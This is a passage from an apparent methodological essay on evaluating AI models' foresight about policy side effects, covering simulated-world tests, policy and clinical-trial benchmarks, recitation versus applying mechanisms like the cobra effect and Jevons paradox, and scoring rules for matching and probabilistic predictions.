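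This gives a known outcome for each version, which no historical record can provide. Luck affects each run, so the difference between two runs reflects chance as well as the decision. Lee and colleagues propose running the same world many times with different random numbers, which would give a probability to score predictions against.

Nine models had almost no trouble reading the reports but had difficulty forecasting. On yes-or-no questions, their Brier scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The average score worsened from 0.205 at turn 90 to 0.264 at turn 270.

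The researchers also tried two interventions, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. All nine models made somewhat better forecasts of the changed world when told about the change. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without an intervention, 0.165 with a meaningless one and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responded to the content of the intervention and not just to the word "if". But it evidently responded in the wrong way, since a constant forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, and lower scores are better.

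The simulation mainly leaves out people. The computer players follow fixed rules, so second-order effects in Freeciv depend on a program, and nobody lobbies for a different threshold or breeds rats to collect a bounty. A model may also know from the game's public documentation what a republic does, which would help it in Freeciv but not with a real constitution.

Across 30 models, scores in the game had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark based on real events. The correlation was 0.63 for the nearest horizon and not statistically significant for several later ones. Game scores correlated about as well with a general index of AI capability, so the link may only mean that more capable models tend to do better at both the game and ForecastBench.

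### Choosing between the approaches

| | Outcome knowledge | Horizon | Models | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects after the cutoff | None, if the cutoff is right | Usually months | Frontier | Real decisions |
| Dated models | Little, with some leaks | Years to decades | Weak | Real decisions |
| Output correction | Reduced by an unknown amount | As long as the record | Open models, up to 27 billion parameters in these tests | Real decisions |
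| Simulated worlds | None | Any number of turns | Frontier | Artificial |

The post-cutoff test is the best choice for effects that appear within a year. For slower effects, a tester can use it with several generations of models. Suppose in October 2026 the tester has three models whose knowledge ends in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026. The tester can cleanly test all three on effects that appear within six months of a decision, but only the oldest on effects that take two years. If the oldest model's accuracy falls from 75% at six months to 65% at two years, the newest model's accuracy will probably fall over that period too. The tester can partly check this by seeing whether the middle model loses about as much accuracy as the oldest between six and eighteen months.

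## Applying a mechanism or reciting it

A model that has never learned how a decision turned out has usually still read about many similar ones. Its training text also contains familiar names for second-order effects that make decisions go wrong. These named mechanisms include the cobra effect, Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it), the Jevons paradox (using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it), and risk compensation (people take more risks when they feel better protected).

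A model can name a mechanism without assessing whether it operates in the case at hand. When asked about a bounty on any pest, it can predict from the word "bounty" alone that people will breed the animals for the money. That prediction would be right about Hanoi's rats and probably wrong about Madras's cobras.

### When a mechanism operates

A bounty leads people to breed a pest only under certain conditions:

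- The payer rewards something countable, such as a tail, instead of the result it wants.
- People can breed the animals for less than the reward, and more cheaply than they can catch wild ones.
- The payer can't tell bred animals from wild ones.
- The scheme lasts long enough for breeding to pay.

Hanoi met all four conditions, since rats breed quickly and the city accepted tails as proof. Madras seems not to have met the second, because wild snakes were plentiful and cobras mature slowly. Even where people breed the pest, it becomes more numerous than before only if enough animals escape or their owners release them.

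The conditions for the Jevons paradox are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a car uses 1,000 litres of petrol a year to travel 10,000 km, and a new engine needs 20% less fuel per kilometre. The expected saving is 200 litres. But driving is now cheaper, so the owner may drive further. The rebound is the share of the expected saving that the extra driving uses up:

R = 1 − actual saving / expected saving.

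| Distance after the change | Fuel used | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 km | 800 litres | 200 litres | 0% |
| 11,000 km | 880 litres | 120 litres | 40% |
| 12,500 km | 1,000 litres | 0 | 100% |
| 13,000 km | 1,040 litres | −40 litres | 120% |

If efficiency cuts the fuel needed per unit by a share s, total use changes from E to

E × (1 − s(1 − R)),

which is more than E only if the rebound exceeds 100%. For that, the distance has to rise by more than s / (1 − s), or 25% in this example. If fuel makes up a third of the cost of driving, the new engine cuts the cost per kilometre by less than 7%, and few owners would drive 25% further for that. The paradox is more likely where the resource makes up most of the cost and many people would use much more of the service if it were cheaper.

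Total use can also rise because incomes or populations grow, which isn't a rebound. A rebound of 40% is a real second-order effect, but it cancels only part of the expected savings, so a model that cited the Jevons paradox and predicted higher fuel use would be wrong.

Risk compensation has the same kind of threshold. If a seat belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 40%, deaths rise only if crashes rise by more than 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. A model that applies a mechanism has to estimate whether the case passes the threshold.

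### Forty published policy findings

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, the policy benchmark by He, tests whether models get surprising findings wrong more often than expected ones. Its 40 cases come from peer-reviewed studies of policies in 11 countries. The author classed 13 findings as obvious, 6 as ambiguous and 21 as counter-intuitive. Fourteen cases have a yes-or-no question. In the other 26, the model chooses among "increase", "decrease" and "no significant change".

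Four models answered every question ten times under each of five prompts, for a total of 8,000 trials. One prompt was a plain question, and another told the model it was an experienced econometrician. Two asked for reasoning, one step by step and the other in a set template. The last, which the author calls adversarial, mentioned analysts who thought the policy had made no difference.

| | Directional cases | Counter-intuitive directional cases | All cases |
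|---|---|---|---|
| **By model** | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% | 79.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% | 67.6% |
| **By prompt** | | | |
| Template | 94.0% | 85.0% | 96.1% |
| Step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% | 95.5% |
| Plain question | 72.0% | 70.0% | 80.8% |
| Econometrician | 53.3% | 64.7% | 68.6% |
| Adversarial | 34.2% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

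Overall, 79.6% of the answers were correct. But always answering "no" to the yes-or-no questions and "decrease" in the directional cases would get 70% of the 40 cases right, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did. The right answer to all 14 yes-or-no questions is "no". In the 26 directional cases, it is "decrease" 14 times, "increase" 12 times and "no significant change" never.

The answer key also complicates the comparison between prompts. The econometrician prompt made models cautious, and 65% of their errors on directional cases under that prompt were "no significant change". The adversarial prompt also pushed them towards that answer. Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may therefore come from making models commit to a direction.

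The author's main finding is that step-by-step reasoning helps less when the result is surprising. Compared with the plain question, it raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious directional cases and by 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that current models can't fully override strong intuitions. But only eight directional cases are counter-intuitive, and each accounts for 40 of their 320 step-by-step trials. The models got about 52 of those trials wrong, so two difficult cases could have produced all the errors. GPT-5.2 did as well on the surprising cases as on the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a fundamental limitation.

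Averaged over all prompts, accuracy on directional cases was 68.2% for obvious findings and 69% for counter-intuitive ones. If intuition were the main obstacle, the obvious cases should have been much easier. The paper nevertheless calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, because differences between cases account for 67% of the variance that its regression leaves unexplained. But the regression had already controlled for the three categories, so they don't explain those differences.

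The intuitiveness labels are also less firmly established than they appear, because the author alone assigned them. Three annotators predicted the outcomes without seeing the answers and got 63–65% of the cases right. Their agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and this measures agreement on the predictions, not on the labels. The labels overlap with question format, since 13 of the 14 yes-or-no cases are counter-intuitive.

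### The daycare fines

The models did worst on right-to-carry laws (38% correct), where researchers still dispute the answer, and on fines for parents who pick up their children late from daycare (39%). The daycare result is more interesting because the effect of the fines was measured in a famous randomised experiment.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The other four centres never had one. The averages of the published weekly counts are as follows:

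| Late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended, but the increase took time to appear. In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late pickups, slightly fewer than before, so a one-week follow-up would have suggested that the fine worked.

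The popular explanation is that a fine turns an obligation into a service that parents can buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also propose that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared a harsher response if they were late too often. From the fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen, and they still knew this after the fine ended. The fine was small compared with the 15–20 shekels an hour that a babysitter charged.

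The researchers do not claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would stop parents coming late. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) described a similar situation to online survey participants, who anticipated less lateness when there was a fine. What people expect to do is weak evidence against what parents in Haifa did, but it is a reason to treat the original result as dependent on particular conditions rather than as a general law about fines.

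The 39% may not measure what models understand about the fine, because the benchmark's question is ambiguous. The question is what would have happened to lateness if the policy had *not* been implemented, and the keyed answer is "decrease", because lateness would have been lower than it was with the fine. Compared with the weeks before, however, lateness would have stayed about the same, as it did in the four centres without a fine. A model that recalled the experiment perfectly could reasonably answer "no significant change", and one that missed the "not" might answer "increase". Both answers would be marked wrong. The same ambiguity affects the other directional cases and may help to explain why the models got almost a third of the obvious ones wrong. Asking whether late pickups were more frequent with the fine than without it would avoid the problem.

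The paper also reports that a study's citation count was unrelated to accuracy (p = 0.84), and infers that models know the findings but fail to reason with them. This null result is weak evidence because the benchmark included only famous studies, with no obscure ones for comparison. Citations are also a poor measure of how often a model has read about a result. Metcalf and colleagues count more than 2,000 for the daycare paper, but its story also appears in business books and blogs, which citation counts don't cover.

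The studies appeared between 1990 and 2020, before any of the four models finished training, so a correct answer may come from memory, reasoning or both. The benchmark can't separate these, so it doesn't measure foresight.

### Hiding the decision

A cleaner way to test whether a model reasons about a decision is to hide the decision and measure how much worse the prediction gets. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) does this with clinical trials. Its benchmark covers 7,207 trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. For each trial, the model predicts the difference in outcome between the treated patients and the comparison group.

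The model reads the trial's plan, including the disease, the outcome measured and who could take part. It then makes the prediction again from an "intervention-blind" version, which omits the treatment's name and description. Koyun measures skill as

skill = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error of always predicting the average effect).

On 878 comparisons from 655 trials, Claude Sonnet 5 had a skill of 0.570 when it knew the treatment and 0.462 when it did not. It kept about four-fifths of its skill without knowing the drug because it could still predict a good deal from the disease and the type of outcome. Some conditions respond to treatment more than others. Knowing the drug reduced the remaining squared error by 20% (95% confidence interval 8% to 31%). A conventional statistical model trained on older trials did worse with the treatment than without it, with a skill of 0.211 compared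 with 0.297. Without that comparison, the 0.211 might have been mistaken for evidence that the model had learned something about drugs.

Two further checks, on a version of the prompt with slightly more information, suggest that Claude Sonnet 5 did use the drug's identity. When Koyun swapped the two groups, the predicted effect changed sign in 86% of the comparisons where the original prediction was not close to zero. When Koyun replaced the real drug with an unrelated one, such as the allergy medicine loratadine in a heart or diabetes trial, the squared error was 87% higher than when the prompt named no drug.

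The 20% may understate how much the treatment matters to the predictions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the class of drug correctly 45% of the time from the blind version alone, against 2% by chance, so the blind predictions already included some knowledge of the treatment. The 20% may also be an overstatement, because a drug's name may help a model recall the published result. None of the 878 comparisons was recent enough to rule this out for Claude Sonnet 5. On 217 comparisons from after the cutoff of an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B, knowing the drug removed 1% of the error, but the interval, from −10% to 12%, is too wide to show whether recall contributed to the 20%.

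The design applies fairly directly to policies. The tester prepares three versions of each case file. The first describes the decision, and the second omits it but keeps the background, the people affected and the questions. The third substitutes a different but plausible decision, such as a poster campaign instead of a fine. The tester scores the AI's forecasts from all three versions against what followed the real decision. If the Brier score is 0.16 with the decision and 0.20 without it, knowing the decision removed 20% of the error. Forecasts made with the substitute should score worse than those made with no decision, at least where the substitute's effects would have differed from the real decision's.

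Policies are harder to hide from a model than drugs. A question about whether residents will farm rats gives away the bounty, so the tester needs a fixed list of questions that would suit many decisions. The background can also reveal the decision, because governments usually respond to the problem it describes. As with the trials, the tester should ask a model to guess the missing decision and report how often it succeeds. The outcomes also need to date from after the model's training cutoff. Otherwise, the description of the decision may only help the model remember what happened.

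### Changing one condition

The blind test can show that a model's prediction depends on the decision, but not that it also depends on the conditions under which the decision has its usual effect. A model that predicts every fine will backfire would also change its answer when the fine is hidden. To detect such a model, the tester has to keep the decision the same and change the circumstances.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this approach in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They gave models 11 familiar kinds of task under unfamiliar rules that call for the same method. GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit additions right in ordinary base 10 but 23.4% in base 9, where 8 + 1 makes 10. When it reasoned step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It had mostly understood the rule, since it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. With 16 worked examples,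 its accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%.

The researchers concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy", because GPT-4 usually did better than chance under the new rules but worse than under the old ones. The scores are three years old and of little use for judging current models, but the test design is still useful, including its simple check that the model understood the new rules.

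*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to real economic findings. It uses 415 pairs of published studies that measure comparable effects in different settings. One pair measures how a higher subsidy affects insurance take-up, first in an experiment in China's Jiangxi province and then in CommCare, a subsidised insurance exchange. The model reads the first study's finding and predicts whether the second found a positive effect, a negative effect, no significant effect or mixed results. In 124 of the pairs, the two studies reported different results.

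Nineteen models got 74.75% of the pairs right on average. Simply copying the first result would get 70.1%. On the 124 pairs with different results, where copying always fails, the average was 44.27%. The researchers also tried leaving out the first study, or replacing it with an unrelated one:

| Average accuracy | No other study | Unrelated study | Related study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies agree (291 pairs) | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
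| Two studies differ (124 pairs) | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

A relevant precedent therefore raised scores when it applied but lowered them otherwise. The drop was larger, at 17 points, for the 50 pairs in which the effect reversed direction. An unrelated study lowered scores by about four points in both cases, so most of the harm came from following the precedent rather than from having more to read. This is close to what we would expect from a model that recites a known effect without checking whether the new setting differs.

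The models also did poorly when a study reported no significant effect, predicting that result correctly only 19% of the time. A named mechanism always implies an effect in some direction, so a model that relies on named mechanisms will predict too many effects.

These labels have limits. A language model extracted them from the papers, although economists who checked a sample approved 87% of those in the final set. Two studies' findings may also differ because of their methods or sample sizes, and a small study can miss a real effect.

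Accuracy also varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 80.6% of the pairs with different results, and GPT-5.2 on 47.6%. Memory doesn't obviously explain the scores. Accuracy was unrelated to how often the first study had been cited, as in the 40-case benchmark, but this test used far more papers. On studies from after the models' cutoffs, accuracy was 4.7 points lower for the proprietary models and 1.0 point higher for the open ones. This is better evidence than the 40 cases provide, though all the papers appeared in leading journals.

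### Separating application from recitation

A foresight test can include paired cases. Real pairs are best because both outcomes are known. For example, the Hanoi rats and the Madras cobras differ mainly in how fast the animals breed. The tester should give credit only when the model gets both cases right. A model that always predicts that people will breed the animals would get half the cases right but none of the pairs, and random yes-or-no guesses would get a quarter of the pairs right.

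Real decisions rarely differ in only one respect, so the tester may also want to edit a case. Suppose a company pays staff for every invoicing error they find. If the same staff write the invoices, they can make errors in order to find them, and the tester could remove that opportunity by having outside auditors do the checking instead. Likewise, the daycare case could be edited so that the contract already provides for excluding a child after three late pickups. That should weaken the fine's effect if it came from parents learning that nothing worse would happen.

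An edited case has no recorded outcome, so the tester can't mark the prediction as true or false. But the tester can check whether the probability moves in the expected direction after a relevant edit and stays the same after an irrelevant one, such as a different day for paying the fine. The tester should also use a separate question to confirm that the model detected the change.

The tester can also leave terms such as "perverse incentive" out of the case file. The file should instead describe who pays, for what and how anyone checks, in a setting that no popular anecdote covers. The score should depend on the predicted effect, not on whether the model names the mechanism. A model that does well only when the file names the mechanism has probably learned to associate that name with a particular story.

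In the reverse test, the tester adds the label to a case where the mechanism doesn't operate, for example by writing in the Madras file that critics fear a cobra effect. If a model's forecast depends on whether the mechanism's conditions are present, the label should hardly change it. In the 40-case benchmark, accuracy on directional cases was 72% with the plain question and 34.2% with the adversarial prompt, which suggests that models can be easy to sway. The suggestion should be right in some cases and wrong in others, because otherwise a model could score well by ignoring suggestions.

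Finally, the test needs fines, taxes and subsidies that worked, since collections of famous cases contain too many that backfired. The list that He compiled includes two that worked, California's tobacco control programme of 1988, which reduced smoking, and Mexico's PROGRESA, which paid poor families to keep their children in school. If a model predicts that the tobacco tax will create a thriving black market and that the payments will destroy parents' motivation, both predictions are false alarms, even if they fit a familiar story.

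### Experts and stored patterns

One could object that experts also reason from precedent. An experienced regulator who hears about a new bounty thinks of earlier bounties rather than deriving human behaviour from first principles. Lee and colleagues gave three economists ten questions from each of their tasks. On pairs with different results, the economists got 47.2% right, compared with an average of 36.3% for the proprietary models on the same questions. When the researchers deliberately misreported the first study's result, the economists got only 23.3% right, compared with 50.3% for the models. There are too few questions to rank the two groups, but the economists found the task hard and could also be misled by a precedent.

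Wu and colleagues suspect that people can adapt to unfamiliar rules given enough time, even if they make mistakes at first, but their study didn't test people.

The objection is right that relying on stored patterns is not a defect in itself. For a typical decision, the usual result is often the best forecast. But the model also needs to have learned when the pattern holds. Knowing why the rat bounty failed lets an expert recognise that a cobra bounty is different, which knowing only the story would not.

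Evidence of such transfer would have to come from decisions whose effects appeared after the model's cutoff, in settings without a well-known example. The model would have to predict the effect where its conditions hold and not where one of them fails, and do better than someone who copies the most similar precedent. Where the direction of the effect depends on a threshold, as in the Jevons paradox, the model should also get the rough size right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 80.6% on pairs with different results is the closest evidence so far, since copying would have scored zero. But Lee and colleagues report accuracy after the cutoff only as an average over groups of models, so some of that 80.6% may come from memory. A similar score on pairs where the second study appeared after Gemini's own cutoff would be much stronger evidence.

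## Scoring partial and probabilistic foresight

Suppose a model predicts that fining parents for late daycare pickups will immediately cause a slight increase in late pickups. When daycares in Haifa introduced such a fine, late pickups roughly doubled, but not in the first week. The prediction was right about the direction of the change but wrong about its size and timing. A prediction that gave an increase a 40% chance would also be partly right. How much credit each prediction gets depends on the scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change which model ranks first.

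### Set questions and free lists

With set questions, the tester chooses which effects to ask about and the model gives a probability for each. This is easy to score, but the questions give away the effects. A model that would not have listed rat farming may still give it a 60% chance when asked. With a free list, the model must generate the effects itself, and the tester has to decide whether "residents will abuse the scheme" counts as predicting rat farms.

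*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues for open questions because a model with faulty reasoning still has a 50% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and because foresight often consists of seeing possibilities that nobody has listed. The paper's questions each have one correct answer, usually of one to three words, such as the name of Ukraine's next prime minister. The effects of a decision are harder to grade, because there are many of them and a model can describe each in many ways.

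A tester can ask a model both to list effects and to give probabilities for specific ones, if the list comes first. Suppose the model lists two of four recorded effects, then gives a third a 70% chance when asked about it. The model could judge the third effect but didn't think of it. That omission matters little to an analyst who works from a checklist, but it matters a lot if the model will act without being prompted.

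The share of questions about effects that did not occur can change how models rank. In SocietyBench, a test on five disguised events, Wang and colleagues used about equal numbers of true and false events. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.4 on events that happened and 84.3 on those that didn't, while GPT-5.5 scored 73.5 and 78.3. GPT-5.5 is clearly ahead on an even mix, but if nine in ten events had been false and the answers had stayed the same, Claude Opus 4.8 would have led by about 81 to 78. Testers should therefore report the two scores separately and tell every model what share of false events to expect. When Wang and colleagues removed the false events they had invented, the average score fell by 3.4 points, so those questions had been easier than the rest.

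### Matching a list to the record

Detailed matching rules already existed before large language models. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (2014) describes a system that forecast protests in ten Latin American countries from news, social media and other public data. Each forecast gave a date, a place, a type of protest and the group taking part. An independent organisation compiled the record of actual protests from newspapers. Adapted to the effects of a decision, the procedure is as follows:

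1. Split the model's answer into claims with one affected party and one change each. "Chipmakers will lose sales and lobby for looser limits" contains two.
2. Remove duplicates and claims that only restate the case file.
3. Decide which claims could match which recorded effects. EMBERS required the same country, dates within seven days of each other, and a forecast issued before the newspapers reported the protest.
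4. Score how closely each eligible pair agrees.
5. Pair claims with effects one to one, so that the total score is as high as possible.
6. Count the claims and the effects left without a partner.

Pairing one to one stops a model from getting credit for five versions of the same prediction, or for five effects with one vague prediction. Maximising the total matters because some predictions fit several effects. "Other governments will react" could match either China's complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the Dutch and Japanese export controls. If the tester pairs it with the complaint, the more specific prediction "China will complain to the WTO" has no effect left to match.

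The counts give two measures:

precision = matched predictions / all predictions

recall = matched effects / all recorded effects.

A model that lists only near-certain consequences will have high precision, and one that lists every consequence it can generate will have high recall. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) found that some analysts preferred high recall and filtered the warnings themselves, while others preferred fewer, more reliable warnings. A tester should therefore report both precision and recall.

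A strict matching rule can make recall almost meaningless. In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents answer forecasting questions and draw a graph of the events that would lead to the outcome. A program then checked how many of the five most important recorded events appeared in the graph, requiring similar wording and dates within seven days. Agents that could search only earlier documents answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, but their graphs matched 9.8% of the key events. Agents with live web access, which could read about what had happened, answered 88.8% correctly and matched only 10.5% of the events. Most of the low recall therefore probably comes from the matching rule and the answer key, rather than from agents being right for the wrong reasons.

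The key also contained errors. Human annotators reviewed 492 of the recorded events and rejected 23% because the event was fabricated, had the wrong date or did not appear in the cited source. They could not settle another 8.7%. The program that compiled the events had to keep adding them until it had more than ten for each question, which may have led it to include filler. A tester can measure the combined effect of such problems by having someone who has read about the aftermath list its effects from memory, then score that list against the key. If its recall is only 60%, no model can reasonably be expected to do much better.

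### Using a language model as the judge

A program that compares strings of text can't do this matching well. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "the FBI" when the answer key has "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Testers therefore usually use a language model to judge matches. This works well for short answers. The two models that Chandak and colleagues used as graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and a manual check found them accurate in at least 95% of cases.

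Those figures are for names and places, and don't apply to effects described in a sentence or two. The main danger is a lenient judge. *Memory-R2* (2026), which tests how well AI agents remember earlier conversations, instructs its judge to accept an answer that "touches on the same topic/date" as the correct one. That is sensible for deciding whether "7 May" means "May 7", but in a foresight test it could give credit for predicting a rise in chip exports when they fell. *RPRA* (2026) also notes that model judges can favour answers of a certain length or style, so a long explanation might be counted as a match when a short one with the same content is not.

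Judges can also rank results similarly but give different average scores. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), two models judged the same 2,070 runs by AI agents. On one measure their scores correlated at 0.92, but one judge's average was 0.427 and the other's was 0.597. A recall of 60% from one test therefore can't be compared with 43% from another test that used a different judge.

The tester can make matching more reliable by hiding which model wrote the list, removing explanations beforehand, and requiring the judge to quote the passage of the record that supports each match. People should label a sample of pairs, including near misses that name the right party but the wrong direction, to measure the judge's error rate. The tester can also match each list against the record of a different but similar decision. If 20% of the predictions about the 2022 chip controls match the effects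 of an unrelated set of sanctions, many of the matches in the real case may also come from generic statements.

### When a prediction has no match

A prediction that matches nothing in the historical record may be false, or nobody may have measured the effect. Suppose a model lists 12 effects of a decision. The record confirms six, contradicts two, and contains no evidence on the other four. Counting every unconfirmed prediction as a false alarm gives a precision of 6/12, or 50%. Counting only the checkable predictions gives 6/8, or 75%. If all four unmeasured effects occurred, the true precision would be 10/12, or 83%. The tester should report the 75% with the range from 50% to 83%.

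Le and colleagues face this problem when they score which of 34 kinds of party a policy affects. Their labels include only the parties named in the record, so they treat recall as the more meaningful measure. Recall doesn't penalize a model for predicting effects that the record omits, though it gives no credit for them either.

The tester can also look for evidence on unmatched predictions afterwards, but must do this for every model and add any newly found effect to the record used for all of them. Otherwise the record will gradually become biased towards whichever model the tester investigated most carefully.

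### Rules for partial credit

EMBERS gave each matched forecast up to four points, one each for date, place, type of protest and group. The date score was

1 − min(days off, 7) / 7,

so a forecast three days out earned 0.57. For place, the score was (l₁ + l₁l₂ + l₁l₂l₃) / 3, where l₁, l₂ and l₃ are 1 if the country, state and city are right and 0 if not. A forecast earned credit for the city only if the state and country were right too.

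A foresight test can use a similar scheme with five parts:

| Part | Full point | Half point | No point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | The specific group | A broader group that includes it | Another group |
| Direction | Correct | – | Wrong; no points for the other parts either |
| Size | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 3 | Further off, or missing |
| Timing | Correct follow-up window | Adjacent window | Further off, or missing |
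| Causal route | The documented chain of responses | Some of its links | A different route, or none |

Suppose a model predicts that the daycare fine will make parents late 50% more often, starting in the first week, because they will treat the fine as a price. The prediction gets one point each for the affected party and the direction of the effect. It gets half a point for size, because late pickups rose by about 105%, roughly twice the predicted increase. It gets nothing for timing, because late pickups fell slightly in the first week. The total is 2.5 out of 4. The tester should leave the mechanism unscored, because researchers have proposed more than one explanation for the increase. Le and colleagues also score the affected party and the direction separately, and leave the mechanism unscored because they have no reliable labels for it.

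The tester has to fix the tolerances before seeing any answers, since tightening the tolerance for size from a factor of 3 to a factor of 2 would lower this model's score by half a point. The tolerances should also reflect how precisely the record measures the effect. Requiring a forecast to be within 10% of an estimate makes no sense when the estimate is uncertain by 30%.

Partial credit makes it easy to earn points without foresight. One component of EMBERS repeated common combinations of place, type, group and weekday from the previous three months, and its matched forecasts averaged 3.0 points out of 4, compared with 3.11 for the full system. When the developers tightened the matching by also requiring the predicted place to be within 300 km of the real one, EMBERS's lead over a similar base-rate model grew from about 0.4 points to 1.0. Someone testing foresight can write a stock answer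 that fits almost any decision, such as "costs will rise, some firms will object and others will find a way around it", score it on every case, and report how far each model's score exceeds the stock answer's.

Testers can also deal with vagueness by asking for probabilities at several levels of detail. For example, they can ask how likely it is that any government will retaliate, that China will, and that China will file a WTO complaint within three months. A forecaster who foresees only the general outcome can do well on the broadest question but not on all three. The probabilities must not rise as the detail increases, so testers can also check them for consistency.

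### The cost of a long list

If each item on a free list has a probability, the tester can score it with a version of the Brier score that Chandak and colleagues use for open answers. An item with probability q earns

1 − (1 − q)² if it matches, and −q² if it does not.

If the true probability is p, a model maximizes its expected gain by stating q = p, which gives p². Because p² is never negative, adding another item with an honest probability never lowers the expected total. A hundred effects with a 10% chance each would add as much on average as one certain effect.

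The tester can stop this by subtracting a fixed penalty for each item listed. With a penalty of 0.04, listing an item raises the expected score only if p² is greater than 0.04, meaning its probability is above 20%. The penalty doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still has no reason to exaggerate. A low penalty suits a test of whether a model can warn of unlikely disasters, while a higher one is better for testing reports that a busy person will read. The tester has to tell the model the rule in advance.

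Recall is still worth reporting alongside this score. When Chandak and colleagues trained models to maximise accuracy alone, their probabilities became less reliable. When they trained on the adapted Brier score alone, the models explored less on hard questions, perhaps because a wrong answer assigned a probability near zero receives almost no penalty.

### Weighting effects by severity and by who bears them

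So far, a delayed shipment counts as much as a factory closure. A tester can give each recorded effect a weight w and compute

weighted recall = total weight of matched effects / total weight of all effects.

If a model finds two effects with weight 1 and misses one with weight 8, its recall falls from 67% to 20%.

The weights are hard to agree on. Barnett and colleagues used a dataset in which six or seven lay people rated the severity, magnitude and plausibility of each of 234 AI-related harms. Agreement between raters averaged only 0.07, where 1 is perfect. These were imagined harms from short scenarios, and people might agree more about documented ones. Even so, a single set of weights from a small panel would be largely arbitrary. It is better to use measurable quantities where possible, such as deaths, jobs or money lost, and to report the scores under several sets of weights. If two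 models swap places under different weights, their ranking depends on a value judgement, which the tester should state.

Historical records also cover some affected parties better than others. Large companies file lawsuits, lobby and publish accounts, so a record contains many of the effects on them but few of the effects on their customers or cleaners. Le and colleagues acknowledge that public records capture lobbying and litigation better than private negotiation. If every recorded effect counts equally, a model can score well by concentrating on well-documented parties. The tester can correct for this by computing recall for each affected group and averaging the results. It also helps to report recall separately for parties named in the decision and parties not named in it, since harm to the latter is easier to overlook.

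When a model's forecasts are probabilities, each effect must have the same weight in the score whether or not it occurs. Suppose a tester triples the penalty for harms that a model underestimates, but not for false alarms. A model that believes a harm has a 25% chance would then get its best expected score by stating 50%. SocietyBench's weights avoid this problem, but they may not suit a foresight test. They fall with the number of days until a question resolves, so a question five days ahead counts almost four times as much as one 90 days ahead. Slow second-order effects would therefore get the least weight.

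### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score for N questions is

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 if the effect occurred and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). Lower is better for both.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating its true probability. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper. Suppose an effect really has a 70% chance:

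| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, the forecaster does better by claiming certainty. Under squared error, it does better by being honest.

SocietyBench's ranking under absolute error reportedly stayed the same under these proper rules, but Wang and colleagues publish the comparison only for GPT-5.5 and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. GPT-5.5's lead grew from 11.0 points to 13.4 with a rescaled Brier score and 19.6 with a rescaled logarithmic score, so the lead is clearly not a product of the scoring rule. The published figures are no evidence about closer pairs, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which tied at 62.5 for calibration.

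The two proper rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score on a question can't exceed 1, but *Proper Calibeating* (2026) points out that the logarithmic score has no upper limit. A model that gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. The choice of rule can therefore change which model ranks higher. Suppose ten effects all occur. One model gives 65% to each, while another gives 90% to nine of them and 1% to the tenth. Lower scores are better on both rules, and the second model has the better Brier score (0.107 against 0.123) but the worse logarithmic score (0.555 against 0.431). The logarithmic score is the better choice if ruling out a real danger would be very harmful, although the tester then needs to agree on a minimum probability, such as 1%, before the test.

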